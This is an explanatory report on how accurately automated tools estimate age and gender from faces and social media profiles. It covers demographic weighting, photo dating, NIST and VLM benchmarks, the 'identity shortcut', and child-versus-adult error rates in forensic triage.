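Social scientists use the same models to estimate the age and gender of people who post online. In the UK, Twitter users are younger and more often male than the general population, so a simple count of opinions on the platform gives too much weight to young men. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes a model called M3, built to correct for this. It estimates age group and gender from a user's profile picture, username, display name and short biography.

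The correction uses inclusion probabilities. For people of age group a and gender g,

π(a, g) = M(a, g) / N(a, g)

where M is the number of them on Twitter and N the number in the population. If a region has 10,000 women aged 40 or over and 200 of them use Twitter, π is 0.02, and each one stands for 1/0.02 = 50 women. If 1,000 of the region's 10,000 men in their twenties use it, π is 0.1, and each stands for 10. Wang and colleagues fitted these probabilities to census figures and M3's own counts. A steady error in M3 therefore partly cancels out, but an error that varies between regions does not. No one acts on the estimate for any single user, which makes this use very different from an investigator's.

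Wang and colleagues also tested how much the picture contributes to M3's estimates. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model wrongly puts people in a class and when it misses people who belong there. On mostly English-language profiles, the score for age was 0.52 with all the information, 0.49 without the picture and 0.35 without the text. For gender, the scores were 0.92, 0.91 and 0.74. Names and biographies were therefore more informative than faces. In a smaller test across 32 languages, removing the text again lowered the scores more than removing the picture, although the difference was smaller.

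Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, repeated the exercise with general-purpose models from OpenAI and 263 profiles from X, as Twitter is now called. They gave the model a little more of each profile at every step:

| Information given to the model | Correct age group | MAE for age (years) | Correct gender |
|---|---|---|---|
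| Username and display name | 35% | 10.0 | 94% |
| … and profile description | 44% | 8.6 | 94% |
| … and one post | 51% | 7.1 | 95% |
| … and two more posts | 52% | 6.9 | 97% |
| … and profile picture | 58% | 5.5 | 98% |

The picture reduced the age error by 1.4 years, about as much as the first post did. It barely changed the result for gender, which was usually clear from the name. Yang and colleagues switched from GPT-5 to GPT-4o for the last step because they could not send images to GPT-5, so some of the change may come from the model rather than the picture.

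These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy on ordinary profiles. Yang and colleagues included only people who had posted about their birthday and whose gender seemed clear, and replaced ambiguous cases with new ones. Their annotators judged gender from pronouns, first names and selfies, much the same evidence the model received, so the 98 percent figure measures how often the model agreed with human observers. The age errors are approximate because Yang and colleagues calculated them from the midpoints of six age groups.

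Zhong and colleagues had no labels for most of their users, so they ran two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's, on the same profile pictures and compared the results. The services agreed on gender for about 88.5 percent of the pictures with one face, and their age estimates were within ten years of each other for about 80 percent. The researchers then dropped the users on whom the services disagreed. This removes many errors, but not those that both services make, and it may exclude the kinds of people whose faces are hard for the software to classify.

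Researchers also apply ready-made models to much larger collections. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) uses DeepFace and another free model, FairFace, to examine who appears in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, in order to measure bias in the collection rather than profile individuals. Other studies don't use faces. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) asks language models with web access to infer a user's gender and age group from their posts, given only a username or profile link.

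### Dating a photo from the faces in it

An age estimate can also help to establish when a photo was taken. Paplhám and Franc (2025), in *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation*, start from a simple sum:

year of photo = year of birth + age in the photo

Suppose an undated copy of the beach photo turns up, and the photo was actually taken in 2014. Lena was born in 1980, Tomas in 1953 and Emil in 1998. The software estimates their ages as 38, 58 and 18, and adding these to their birth years gives 2018, 2011 and 2016. The average is 2015, which is only one year off because the errors partly cancel out.

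Paplhám and Franc do not average single ages. Their age estimator gives a probability for every possible age, and adding the year of birth turns these into probabilities for every possible year. In the simplest version of their method, the software then multiplies the probabilities from all the faces:

P(year) ∝ P₁(year − b₁) × P₂(year − b₂) × … × Pₙ(year − bₙ)

Here b₁ to bₙ are the years of birth, P₁ to Pₙ are the age probabilities for each face, and ∝ means the software rescales the results so they add up to 1. If one face gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for 2013, 2014 and 2015, and another gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the products are 0.06, 0.30 and 0.03. After rescaling they become 0.15, 0.77 and 0.08, so the probability of 2014 is higher with both faces than with either alone.

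The full version also accounts for uncertainty about who is in the picture and uses information about when each person was active. For an actor, this might be the number of film stills from each decade.

To test the method, Paplhám and Franc collected 1.1 million pictures from a Czech and Slovak film database, with about 1.65 million faces of known people. These are some of the average errors, in years:

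| Average age of the known people | One known face | Two known faces | Three known faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 30–39 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 50–59 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 70 and over | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Using more faces reduces the error at every age, but by less than it would if the errors were independent. Averaging n independent errors of similar size divides their typical size by √n, so three faces would reduce an error of 3.4 years to about 2.0. The actual error with three faces is 2.5 years for people in their thirties. One possible reason is that faces in the same picture share the same light and camera, which the method doesn't account for. If harsh light makes everyone look four years older, every face gives a date four years too late, and multiplying the probabilities makes the wrong date look more certain.

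The dates in the test are also approximate. Paplhám and Franc used each film's release year, though films are usually shot earlier, and their estimates were on average a few years earlier than the release.

They compared the method with a network that dates a picture from the whole scene, including clothes and colours, and concluded that the face method is more accurate when at least two people in the picture are known. Their breakdown by age suggests the two methods are closer in accuracy. Averaged over all ages, the errors with one known face are about 4.2 years for the face method and 3.3 for the scene network, compared with 3.4 and 3.3 with two faces, and 2.9 and 3.0 with three.

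The scene network had an advantage, however, because it trained on pictures from the same database and may have learned to recognise frequent actors. On pictures without known faces, its average error rose to 5.35 years. The face method cannot date such pictures because it needs at least one person whose identity and year of birth are known. According to Paplhám and Franc, most of the face method's worst errors came from mistaken identity, for example when an actor wore a mask or heavy make-up.

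Neither set of errors is much of a guide to errors on private snapshots. A small test of PhotoDater, the genealogy company MyHeritage's tool for dating family pictures, gives some reason for caution. In *MyHeritage introduces AI tool for estimating when family photographs were taken*, Collins compared its estimates with those of a magazine's photo expert. The expert dated a portrait of two young men to 1880–1885 from their clothes, while PhotoDater dated it to 1918.

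Paplhám and Franc suggest that journalists and forensic analysts could use photo dating to check whether a picture is as old as someone claims. An average error of three or four years limits the method to large gaps between the claimed and actual dates. It could expose a "new" photo of a politician who looks 20 years younger than he is, but it could not distinguish last summer's photo from this summer's.

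### What an estimate adds to a profile

If a profile states an age, that figure is usually more accurate than an estimate from the picture, so the estimate is useful mainly as a check. If the profile lists an age of 34 and the software estimates 38, the difference is within the normal range of error. If the software estimates 60, the person may have lied about their age or used someone else's picture, or the software may be wrong.

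When false ages are rare, most flagged profiles will be honest. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 profiles state a false age, and that an investigator flags every profile where the estimated age differs from the stated age by more than ten years. If this catches 16 of the 20 and also flags 5 percent of the 980 honest profiles, 49 of the 65 flagged profiles will be honest. An honest profile could be flagged just because its picture is old.

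An estimate adds more when the profile states no age, but how much more depends on what else the profile contains. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that when an account has a full name, a biography and several posts, the picture improves a guess that was already possible. The picture may be the only clue if the account has just a made-up username and no posts. An estimate can also help an investigator choose between accounts with the same name. If they are looking for a Tomas of about 60, it can distinguish a man of that age from a teenager, but not a man of 58 from one of 63. To work out the person's current age, the investigator also needs to know when the photo was taken, and the date of the post gives only the latest possible date.

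## How accurate are the estimates on photos found online?

On a mix of web, celebrity and private photos, the best general-purpose models misjudge a person's age by four to five years on average. The free tools that an OSINT user is likely to download are off by about five to twelve years. Commercial software is off by two or three years on official photos of young adults, but most pictures on social media are very different from visa photos. The two largest tests, by Ren and colleagues and by NIST, measure only age, not gender.

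### A comparison of 34 models

In February 2026, Ren and colleagues ran 12 vision-language models and 22 specialised age estimators on the same 1,100 photos. The photos came from eight collections that researchers often use to test age estimation, with 400 from AgeDB and 100 from each of the others. The team chose specialised models whose weights anyone can download, because it wanted to measure what people can run themselves.

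The VLMs had an average MAE of 5.65 years and the specialised models 9.88. The four models with eight or nine age classes account for part of the gap, but without them the specialised average is still 8.74 years. Even the ten best specialised models averaged 7.48. These are the results for some individual models:

| Model | MAE (years) | How a user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 4.32 | Google's paid online service |
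| MiVOLO | 5.10 | Free download |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.21 | OpenAI's paid online service |
| DEX | 7.19 | Free download |
| InsightFace | 11.67 | Free download |

The figure for InsightFace, a face analysis toolbox, covers only six of the eight collections, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. InsightFace is one of four models that do several face tasks at once, and their average error was 9.94 years. The group also includes DeepFace, the library in Soler and colleagues' profiling tool.

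Given DEX's average error, an estimate of 27 or 41 would not be unusual for Lena, who is 34. MiVOLO is clearly the best of the free options, but a user has to know to choose it. VLMs are cheap to use. Ren and colleagues put the cost at $200 to $1,000 for a million photos, or at most a tenth of a cent each. However, most VLMs require sending the photo to another company, which may be a reason for an investigator to avoid them.

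The comparison omits Levi and Hassner's network because its weights were no longer available from their host. Copies still circulate with tutorials, and Walkow and Pöhn's OSINT tool may use one. The closest evidence of the network's accuracy comes from the four models with similar age classes, whose errors ranged from 13.8 to 16.1 years.

The samples are small. Ren and colleagues repeatedly resampled their results to see how much they depended on the choice of photos. The margin of error was about 0.3 years either way for the best VLMs and about 1 year for the least consistent models. They call the ranking robust, which is fair for the gap between Gemini and DEX, but the models in third to eighth place all have errors between 5.10 and 5.57 years, too close together for their order to mean much. The team also used a single prompt, and the VLM results date from 6 and 7 February 2026. Providers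 update these models often, so newer versions may perform differently.

Five of the ten authors, including Ren, list the company Reality Inc. as an affiliation. None of the models they name comes from that company, so it has no obvious stake in which model performs best. But the paper recommends building small, fast age estimators that learn from VLMs, which a technology company might want to sell.

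### NIST's evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests mostly commercial prototypes, under stricter conditions. Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm for free, up to once every four months. NIST runs the software on photos it does not release, so developers cannot train or tune their software on them. The photos come from government files, which also supply the true ages. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists four main collections totaling 11.5 million images.

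The table below shows the lowest and highest errors for people aged 18 to 24 among the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update of Hanaoka and colleagues' report. The photo descriptions come from NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on one algorithm.

| Photo type | How officials took the photo | Lowest MAE (years) | Highest MAE (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Immigration office, plain background, glasses off | 2.2 | 5.9 |
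| Mugshot | After an arrest, mostly facing the camera | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Visa | US consulates in Mexico, mostly live | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Border | Webcam, often with the head turned or poor light | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The choice of software matters a great deal even on good photos. One algorithm had a mean absolute error of 10.5 years on visa photos but 2.8 on mugshots, so a good result on one type of photo doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Hanaoka and colleagues found that no algorithm was best throughout, because the ranking changed with the type of photo and the person's sex, age and region of birth.

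NIST keeps updating the results, most recently on 29 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026). One of the lowest errors from this year's editions is 1.71 years, for an algorithm from the British company Yoti. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* cites the figure from a post by Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs. The figure is close to a best case because it covers only sharp mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in the February edition, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest errors for women from South Asia and for men and women from West Africa, at 2.5 to 2.9 years. Errors fell further among the newest algorithms in the May edition, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric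 age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

Across all ages, the lowest age-estimation error on NIST's visa photos fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024, a modest gain given how much neural networks improved image analysis over that decade.

These figures don't show that the commercial algorithms are twice as good as Gemini, with its error of 4.32 years, because young adults are the easiest people to estimate. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the best VLMs also had errors below 3 years for people aged 20 to 34, on much more varied photos. The closest thing to a shared test is MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photos of people aged 16 to 77. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had an MAE of 3.85 years there, and MiVOLO had 4.02, its best result on any of the eight collections.

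### Familiar and unfamiliar photos

Research papers often report errors of two or three years for specialised models, far below the errors Ren and colleagues measured. One reason is that researchers often test a model on photos very similar to its training photos. Paplhám and Franc (2023) examined how much this matters in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*.

They found a basic flaw in many tests on MORPH, the collection that researchers most often use to compare methods. MORPH contains several photos of many people, often taken at the same age. If a researcher divides the photos at random, one photo of a man at 34 may end up in the training set and another in the test set. The network can then do well on the second photo by recognising him, even if it has learned little about ageing. Putting all of a person's photos in the same set prevents this, but only about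 10 percent of the papers that used MORPH did so.

NIST had raised a similar problem in its 2014 report. It declined to compare its results with those of academic researchers because they let their software train on part of each collection before testing it on the rest, whereas NIST allowed no training during its test.

Paplhám and Franc then compared eight methods on equal terms. They kept the network, the photos and the preparation the same, and changed only the last layer and the loss. The methods included plain classification, direct regression and an ordinal method. They also did the reverse, keeping plain classification and changing one other part at a time. The ranges below show how far the error moved on MORPH and on CLAP2016, a collection of fewer than 8,000 everyday photos:

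| What they changed | MAE on CLAP2016 (years) | MAE on MORPH (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 4.13–4.65 | 2.78–2.83 |
| Face alignment | 4.49–4.68 | 2.78–2.81 |
| How much of the head the crop shows | 4.49–5.06 | 2.79–2.88 |
| Type of network | 4.06–8.55 | 2.81–4.35 |
| Earlier training on other photos | 4.49–8.73 | 2.81–3.01 |
| Resolution | 4.49–11.34 | 2.81–3.33 |

After the networks had trained on a large set of other photos, no specialised method was reliably better than plain classification. Earlier training and image resolution mattered far more than the choice of method. On CLAP2016, a network that started from random weights had an error of 8.73 years. Training it first on a general collection of images reduced the error to 5.96 years, and adding celebrity photos with age labels reduced it to 4.49.

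In Paplhám and Franc's tests, alignment changed the error by at most 0.19 years on any collection, less than the method did on CLAP2016. These figures hardly support their claim that alignment is also among the factors that matter more than the method. But all three of their alignment procedures started from a correctly detected face. A crop that misses half the face, such as the one in the KDnuggets tutorial, could increase the error much more.

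The study's most important result for OSINT is that models were less accurate on photos from collections other than the one used in their final training. A model whose final training was on MORPH had a mean absolute error of 2.81 years on other people in MORPH, but 6.7 to 9.7 years on the six other collections. A model that finished its training on UTKFace, a more varied collection, had an error of 4.38 years there and 4.8 to 6.6 years elsewhere. None of the specialised methods helped with unfamiliar photos. Running a downloaded model on Instagram pictures also means using it on unfamiliar photos, but the figure on its download page usually comes from tests on familiar ones.

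Training on many more faces helped. Paplhám and Franc tried FaRL, a network that other researchers had trained on about 50 million captioned pictures of faces. It lowered the error on CLAP2016 from 4.49 to 3.38 years, though the error on MORPH rose slightly, from 2.81 to 3.04. This may also help explain the good results of VLMs, which learn from even more captioned pictures.

### Small, blurred, turned and filtered faces

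Faces in online photos are often tiny. If a platform shrinks a photo to 1,080 pixels wide and a face takes up 6 percent of that width, the face is about 65 pixels across. The software enlarges the crop to the size the network needs, but this cannot restore the fine lines around the eyes.

Paplhám and Franc measured how image resolution affects age estimates by training and testing networks on face crops of three sizes. Reducing the crops from 256 to 128 pixels across raised the error on all six photo collections, by 0.1 to 1.4 years. Reducing them to 64 pixels added another 0.1 to 5.4 years. The increases were small for mugshots and largest for everyday photos. On AgeDB, a collection of celebrity photos taken in varied conditions, the error rose from 5.81 years at 256 pixels to 6.90 at 128 and 8.43 at 64.

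These networks had at least trained on small pictures. A downloaded model trained only on sharp faces may do worse on blurry ones, because it has not learned to estimate age or gender without fine detail.

NIST measures sharpness by the number of pixels between the eyes. The average is 69 in its visa photos and 38 in its border photos, while Yoti's error of 1.71 years was measured on photos with 120 to 199 pixels. Emil's face in the beach photo would have roughly 30.

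Of the photos in NIST's main collections, border photos are also the closest to casual snapshots. They show some of the same people as the application photos, which helps to separate the effect of the camera from differences between the people. Hanaoka and colleagues concluded from their first six algorithms that the software does less well on the webcam border photos. The results in the larger table from August 2025 are more mixed. For people aged 18 to 24, 22 of the 33 algorithms had larger errors on border photos than on application photos, 9 had smaller ones and 2 had the same. The error rose from 3.4 to 5.6 years for an algorithm from Jumio, but only from 2.3 to 2.4 for one from Innovatrics.

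So good software can cope with a poor webcam, at least for young adults. But a border officer's webcam is still a fairly easy test, since the traveller stands close to it and usually looks towards it. In photos found online, the face may be partly covered or far from the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues did not work out how much of the extra error comes from blur, lighting or the angle of the head. In 2025, Hanaoka still listed poor-quality photos among the areas that need more work.

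Four of the first six algorithms also made larger errors when people wore glasses, for both men and women. Sunglasses, which are more common in holiday photos, hide the eyes completely, and covering the eyes reduced accuracy more than covering any other part of the face in Rothe and colleagues' experiments with DEX.

Beauty filters are harder to assess because neither NIST nor Ren and colleagues measured their effect. NIST's evaluation also leaves out make-up and disguises. A filter that smooths the skin would probably lower the estimate, since ageing in adults shows largely in skin texture. If Tomas used one, the software might return 45, and the output would not show that the picture had been altered.

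### Several photos of the same person

The estimate also depends on which photo an investigator picks. Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits are as uniform as private photos get, yet PPC Land notes that even the steadiest of the six algorithms produced estimates with a day-to-day standard deviation of more than two years. If the variation follows a bell curve, two such photos from the same week would typically give ages more than two years apart. Estimates from less similar photos, such as one taken at a party and one in a passport booth, would probably differ more.

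Averaging the estimates from many photos would remove much of this scatter, but not an error that all the photos share, such as the roughly five years by which the software overestimated Kalina's age. Another NIST test shows that such personal errors are common. Hanaoka reports that when algorithms received a second photo of the same person along with their true age in it, the error of one algorithm fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years, and that of another from 5.49 to 3.63. Somebody who looks old for their age in one picture tends to look old for their age in the next, and the software can correct for this if it has a reference photo with a known age, which an ordinary age estimator does not have.

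Old photos add a different kind of error. Suppose Tomas's profile picture is five years old, and the software is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate his age in the picture by four years. Compared with his present age, the estimate is then either one year or nine years too low, so the average error rises from four years to five. Tests by NIST and tests on the research collections avoid this problem because they compare the estimate with the person's age on the day of the photo.

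### The identity shortcut

VLMs can estimate a famous person's age from information in their training data instead of from the face, an error that specialised models mostly cannot make. Imgrund and colleagues measured this tendency in May 2026 and call it the identity shortcut. In their example, the VLM Gemma 3 estimated the actor Will Smith's age as 50 from a photo of him at 32. The estimate was close to his age when the model's training data ended, and it stayed the same when the researchers covered the photo in heavy noise.

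Ideally, they would have compared a VLM's estimates with those of an identical VLM that had never heard of the person. No such twin exists, so they used MiVOLO as a stand-in, because its training photos probably include few celebrities. They took photos from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity pictures, and made two sets. In one, the VLM could name the person. The other was a random selection. They then calculated

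effect of the shortcut = average gap between the VLM and MiVOLO on recognised people − average gap on the random selection

The second term removes the ordinary disagreement between two different models. These are the results, in years:

| VLM | Gap, recognised people | Gap, random selection | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.48 | 3.03 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.55 | 4.39 | 1.16 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 4.57 | 4.16 | 0.41 |
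| Gemma 4 | 3.32 | 3.05 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 3.71 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.82 | 7.89 | −0.07 |

Only the effects for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 are well outside the statistical uncertainty. The method may also understate the effect, since the random selection consists of celebrities too, and a VLM will recognize some of them. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that this explains the odd result for Qwen 3.5, whose estimates differed from MiVOLO's by almost eight years on both sets. They think it uses the shortcut on nearly every celebrity photo, whether or not it identifies the person correctly.

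The effect is an average over many photos, so recognition can shift a single estimate much further. CelebA has no age labels, so the figures measure the size of the shift but not whether it makes the estimate more accurate. Using an actor's current age makes the estimate worse for an old film still but gives the right answer for a photo from last week, even though that answer doesn't come from the face in the photo.

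Famous faces also make VLMs seem less sensitive to poor image quality. Imgrund and colleagues blurred, compressed, darkened and otherwise degraded photos and measured how much the estimates changed. Most of the VLMs' estimates changed much less for celebrities they recognised than for other people, while those from MiVOLO and a small CNN changed about equally for both groups. A VLM that works well on blurry pictures of film stars may therefore do worse on a blurry picture of Lena.

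### Celebrity benchmarks and private people

This matters for Ren and colleagues' comparison because three of their eight collections, with 600 of the 1,100 photos, consist of celebrities. They suspected themselves that VLMs might "cheat" by connecting a face with a known biography. One way to check is to average their results separately for the three celebrity collections and the five others:

| Model | MAE, celebrity collections (years) | MAE, other collections (years) |
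|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| MiVOLO | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| DEX | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Gemini's lead over MiVOLO is larger on the other collections, about 1.0 year compared with 0.5, so celebrity photos do not explain its first place, although it showed the largest shortcut effect. The free model DEX scores better on celebrities than on everyone else. It was trained on photos from IMDb and Wikipedia, and one of the three collections consists of those same photos, so the test may have included some of its training pictures. For a private person, 7.8 years is probably a better guide to DEX's error than the overall 7.19.

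Private people can trigger the shortcut too, when a VLM misidentifies them as someone else. Imgrund and colleagues tested this on 200 pictures from videos that drone owners had shared publicly after the VLMs' training data ended. They compared the VLMs' internal values for these pictures with those for people the models could and could not recognize. By this measure, Qwen 3.5 used the shortcut on about 18 percent of the pictures, Gemma 4 on 11 percent and LLaVA 1.5 on 7 percent, while Gemma 3 and Qwen-VL 2.5 hardly ever did. This evidence is indirect, because a similar pattern of internal values does not prove that the model matched the picture to a particular celebrity. Errors on FG-NET, a collection of photos of 82 people who are not celebrities, also suggest that VLMs use the shortcut on private people. Most of Gemma 3's and Gemma 4's errors there fell around a typical size, with a separate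 cluster of much larger ones.

Telling the models to ignore the person's identity made no real difference. Pushing their internal values towards the pattern for unknown people did help, reducing the error by 10.8 percent on average across five VLMs and two collections. Gemma 3 improved most, as its error on FG-NET fell from 8.36 to 6.24 years, but Gemma 4 got slightly worse on AgeDB. The method requires access to a model's internal values, so it does not work on Gemini or other VLMs that people can only use online.

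The same experiments show that VLMs are not always more accurate than specialised models. Without the correction, the five downloadable VLMs had errors of 6.5 to 13.5 years on AgeDB. On Ren and colleagues' sample of AgeDB, the specialised models MiVOLO and DEX had errors of 5.9 and 7.0 years. The VLMs' advantage in Ren and colleagues' results comes from larger models, most of which a user would have to access through an online service.

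A demonstration on a head of government is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool works on private people. Walkow and Pöhn analysed Olaf Scholz's photo with two small specialised networks, not a VLM, so their tool could not have drawn on stored information about his age. A VLM could get his age right by using training data that gives his birth year as 1958. Scholz's pictures are also unusually well suited to age estimation, since professional photographers take many of them in good light.

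### Human guessers

People are not especially good at guessing ages either. In their longer paper on DEX, Rothe and colleagues quote results for crowd workers who guessed the ages of people in two of the collections that Ren and colleagues later used. Set beside the software, they look like this:

| Who or what estimated the age | MAE on FG-NET (years) | MAE on MORPH (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 6.3 |
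| DEX, after further training on each collection | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| DEX, as Ren and colleagues downloaded it | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| MiVOLO | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The results in each column come from different samples of the same collection, and Ren and colleagues used only 100 photos from each collection, so small differences mean little. When trained on each collection, DEX made smaller errors than the crowd workers on both. Without that training, it was still somewhat better than they were on the mugshots, but its errors on FG-NET were twice as large as theirs. FG-NET includes many photos of young children, who are rare in the celebrity pictures used to train DEX but familiar to the crowd workers.

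Kuprashevich and Tolstykh also compared MiVOLO with human guesses and found it more accurate in most age ranges. So for an investigator with one photo of a stranger, the best models are probably at least as accurate as a quick guess, but some popular free ones may well be less accurate.

The investigator also has information that a specialised model lacks. They can notice that a picture looks filtered, that the software has cropped the wrong face, or that the phone in Lena's hand went on sale ten years ago. They can also decline to guess. Their advantage shrinks if they see the software's estimate first, because seeing "38" beside a face makes that age look plausible and makes it difficult to judge the face independently.

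## How reliably can they tell a child from an adult?

The best models in Ren and colleagues' comparison judged roughly one minor in five to be 18 or over. DeepFace, the free library used in Soler and colleagues' profiling tool, made this mistake with nearly all the minors. The commercial software that NIST tests makes it far less often, but NIST's main test counts people as adults only if they look at least 25, rather than 18.

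### Average error and the age limit

At an age limit, it matters whether a program's estimates are too high or too low, and mean absolute error (MAE) does not show this. Suppose two programs estimate the ages of ten people who are all 17. The first estimates 14 every time and the second estimates 20. Both have an MAE of 3 years, but the first correctly classifies all ten as minors, while the second classifies them all as adults.

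MAE also averages over everyone in a test. If only a tenth of the photos show minors, a model can misjudge nearly all of them without much effect on its average. Two other rates show what happens at the limit:

false adult rate = minors judged to be 18 or over / all minors

false minor rate = adults judged to be under 18 / all adults

In the beach photo, the software judged the only minor, Emil, to be 18, so the false adult rate is 100 percent.

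These are some of the rates that Ren and colleagues measured:

| Model | False adult rate | False minor rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 (VLM) | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (VLM) | 19.2% | 1.4% |
| MiVOLO | 21.2% | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (VLM) | 28.8% | 2.1% |
| DEX | 60.6% | 1.2% |
| InsightFace | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepFace | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| FaceXFormer | 1.9% | 49.8% |

The VLMs' false adult rates ranged from 16 to 29 percent. Of the specialised models in the table, only MiVOLO was in that range. FaceXFormer, which has broad age classes and an MAE of 14 years, had a much lower rate, but only because it also classified half of the adults as minors.

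DeepFace and InsightFace never mistook an adult for a minor, but this doesn't show that they work well. A program that labeled every photo "adult" would also never make that mistake, and it would be right on about 90 percent of these photos, because that is the share showing adults.

Ren and colleagues do not say how many minors they tested, but most of the percentages fit a total of 104. MiVOLO's rate would then be 22 out of 104, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 30 percent. Gemini's lead over MiVOLO would be only two photos. DeepFace's rate fits 103 out of 104, which is too extreme to be explained by chance. InsightFace's rate is less certain because its results cover only six of the eight photo collections, and so fewer minors.

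Accuracy also depends on the minors' ages. A 6-year-old is much easier to tell from an adult than a 17-year-old is, and one of the collections, FG-NET, contains many young children. Most minors with their own social media accounts are teenagers, so even the best models would probably mistake a larger share of them for adults.

### How many of the flagged people are minors?

Suppose MiVOLO processes 10,000 photos, each of a different person, and flags everyone it estimates to be under 18. If 1,000 of the people are minors, it flags 788 and misses 212. It also flags 2.5 percent of the 9,000 adults, or 225 people. Of the 1,013 people flagged, 78 percent are minors.

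If only 100 of the 10,000 are minors, the software flags about 79 of them, along with about 248 adults. Now only 24 percent of the flags are right, although the model's error rates are the same. In general,

share of flags that are right = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m)

where p is the share of minors among the people in the photos, a the false adult rate and m the false minor rate. As with profiles that state a false age, the rarer the minors are, the larger the share of wrong flags.

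The same calculation for other models shows why one figure is not enough to judge them:

| Model | Minors found, of 1,000 | Flags that are right, 1,000 minors | Flags that are right, 100 minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 808 | 87% | 37% |
| MiVOLO | 788 | 78% | 24% |
| InsightFace | 138 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFace | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| FaceXFormer | 981 | 18% | 2% |

Everyone DeepFace flags as a minor is one, but it flags only about 10 of the 1,000 minors and lists the other 990 or so as adults. Someone who checked a few of its flags would get a very good impression of it because they wouldn't see the minors it missed.

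These results are uncertain because the test was small. MiVOLO's false minor rate is consistent with 25 errors among 996 adults, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7 to 3.7 percent. With 100 minors, between 18 and 32 percent of flags would be correct. Investigators also usually don't know the share of minors in a collection, so they can't calculate how likely a flag is to be correct.

### Child-abuse investigations

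Police who investigate child sexual abuse have the strongest case for using this technique. A picture may be evidence of a crime against a child or legal adult pornography, depending on whether the person in it is under 18, and a single case can involve terabytes of material. *Applying Artificial Intelligence for Age Estimation in Digital Forensic Investigations* (Grübl and Lallie, 2022) reports that the UK's national database of child abuse images gained more than 8.3 million unique images between January 2015 and March 2019. Police can match seized files against the database automatically, but this finds only copies of known images. Somebody has to look at the new ones, which is slow and can cause lasting psychological harm. An age estimator could put the pictures most likely to show children first and reduce how much material staff have to view.

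Anda, Lillis and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Borderline Adulthood Facial Age Estimation through Ensemble Learning*, tested how well software does this near the age of 18. They gathered 12,792 ordinary face photos, 492 for each year of age from 0 to 25, and ran two Microsoft services, Amazon's Rekognition and DEX on them. They also trained DEX further on 80 percent of the photos to make their own model, DS13K, which sorts faces into five age classes. Finally, they used standard statistical methods to combine the estimates of all five models:

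| Model or combination | MAE, ages 0–25 (years) | Right class, ages 16–17 | Right class, ages 18–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 3.3 | 15% | 87% |
| How-Old.net (Microsoft) | 5.3 | 3% | 95% |
| Microsoft Azure | 5.3 | 0% | 97% |
| DEX | 6.9 | 17% | 89% |
| DS13K | 4.0 | 68% | 70% |
| Combination by logistic regression | 3.1 | 0.6% | 87% |
| Combination by gradient boosting | 2.4 | 61% | 68% |

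The logistic regression had a lower average error than any single model, yet it put fewer than one in a hundred of the 16- and 17-year-olds in the right age class. DEX had the highest average error but classified this group more accurately than Amazon and Microsoft did. A 16-year-old whose age is estimated as 15 also counts as wrong, so not every error classifies a teenager as an adult. But Anda and colleagues found that the existing models tended to overestimate ages in this range, so these models would often have classified the teenagers as adults.

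DS13K's 68 percent is a large improvement, but its highest class is 18–25, so the 30 percent of young adults it got wrong were all classed as minors. Unlike the Amazon and Microsoft services, it was also trained on photos from the same collection, so it would probably do worse on photos from other collections. The gradient boosting result has a similar weakness because it uses DS13K's estimates, apparently including those for photos DS13K was trained on. All these results date from 2019, and the online services may have changed since.

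Anda and colleagues argue that missing a child is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes some of an investigator's time, but a victim whom the software classifies as an adult may never be noticed. This is a good reason to accept a high false minor rate, up to a point. Many police forces have backlogs of several years, and if most flags are wrong, real victims are again far back in the queue.

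In an earlier evaluation from 2018, some of the same researchers covered ages 0 to 77 and attributed the poor estimates for minors mainly to a lack of suitable photos with reliable age labels. The shortage is hard to fix because there are good ethical reasons not to collect children's photos on a large scale.

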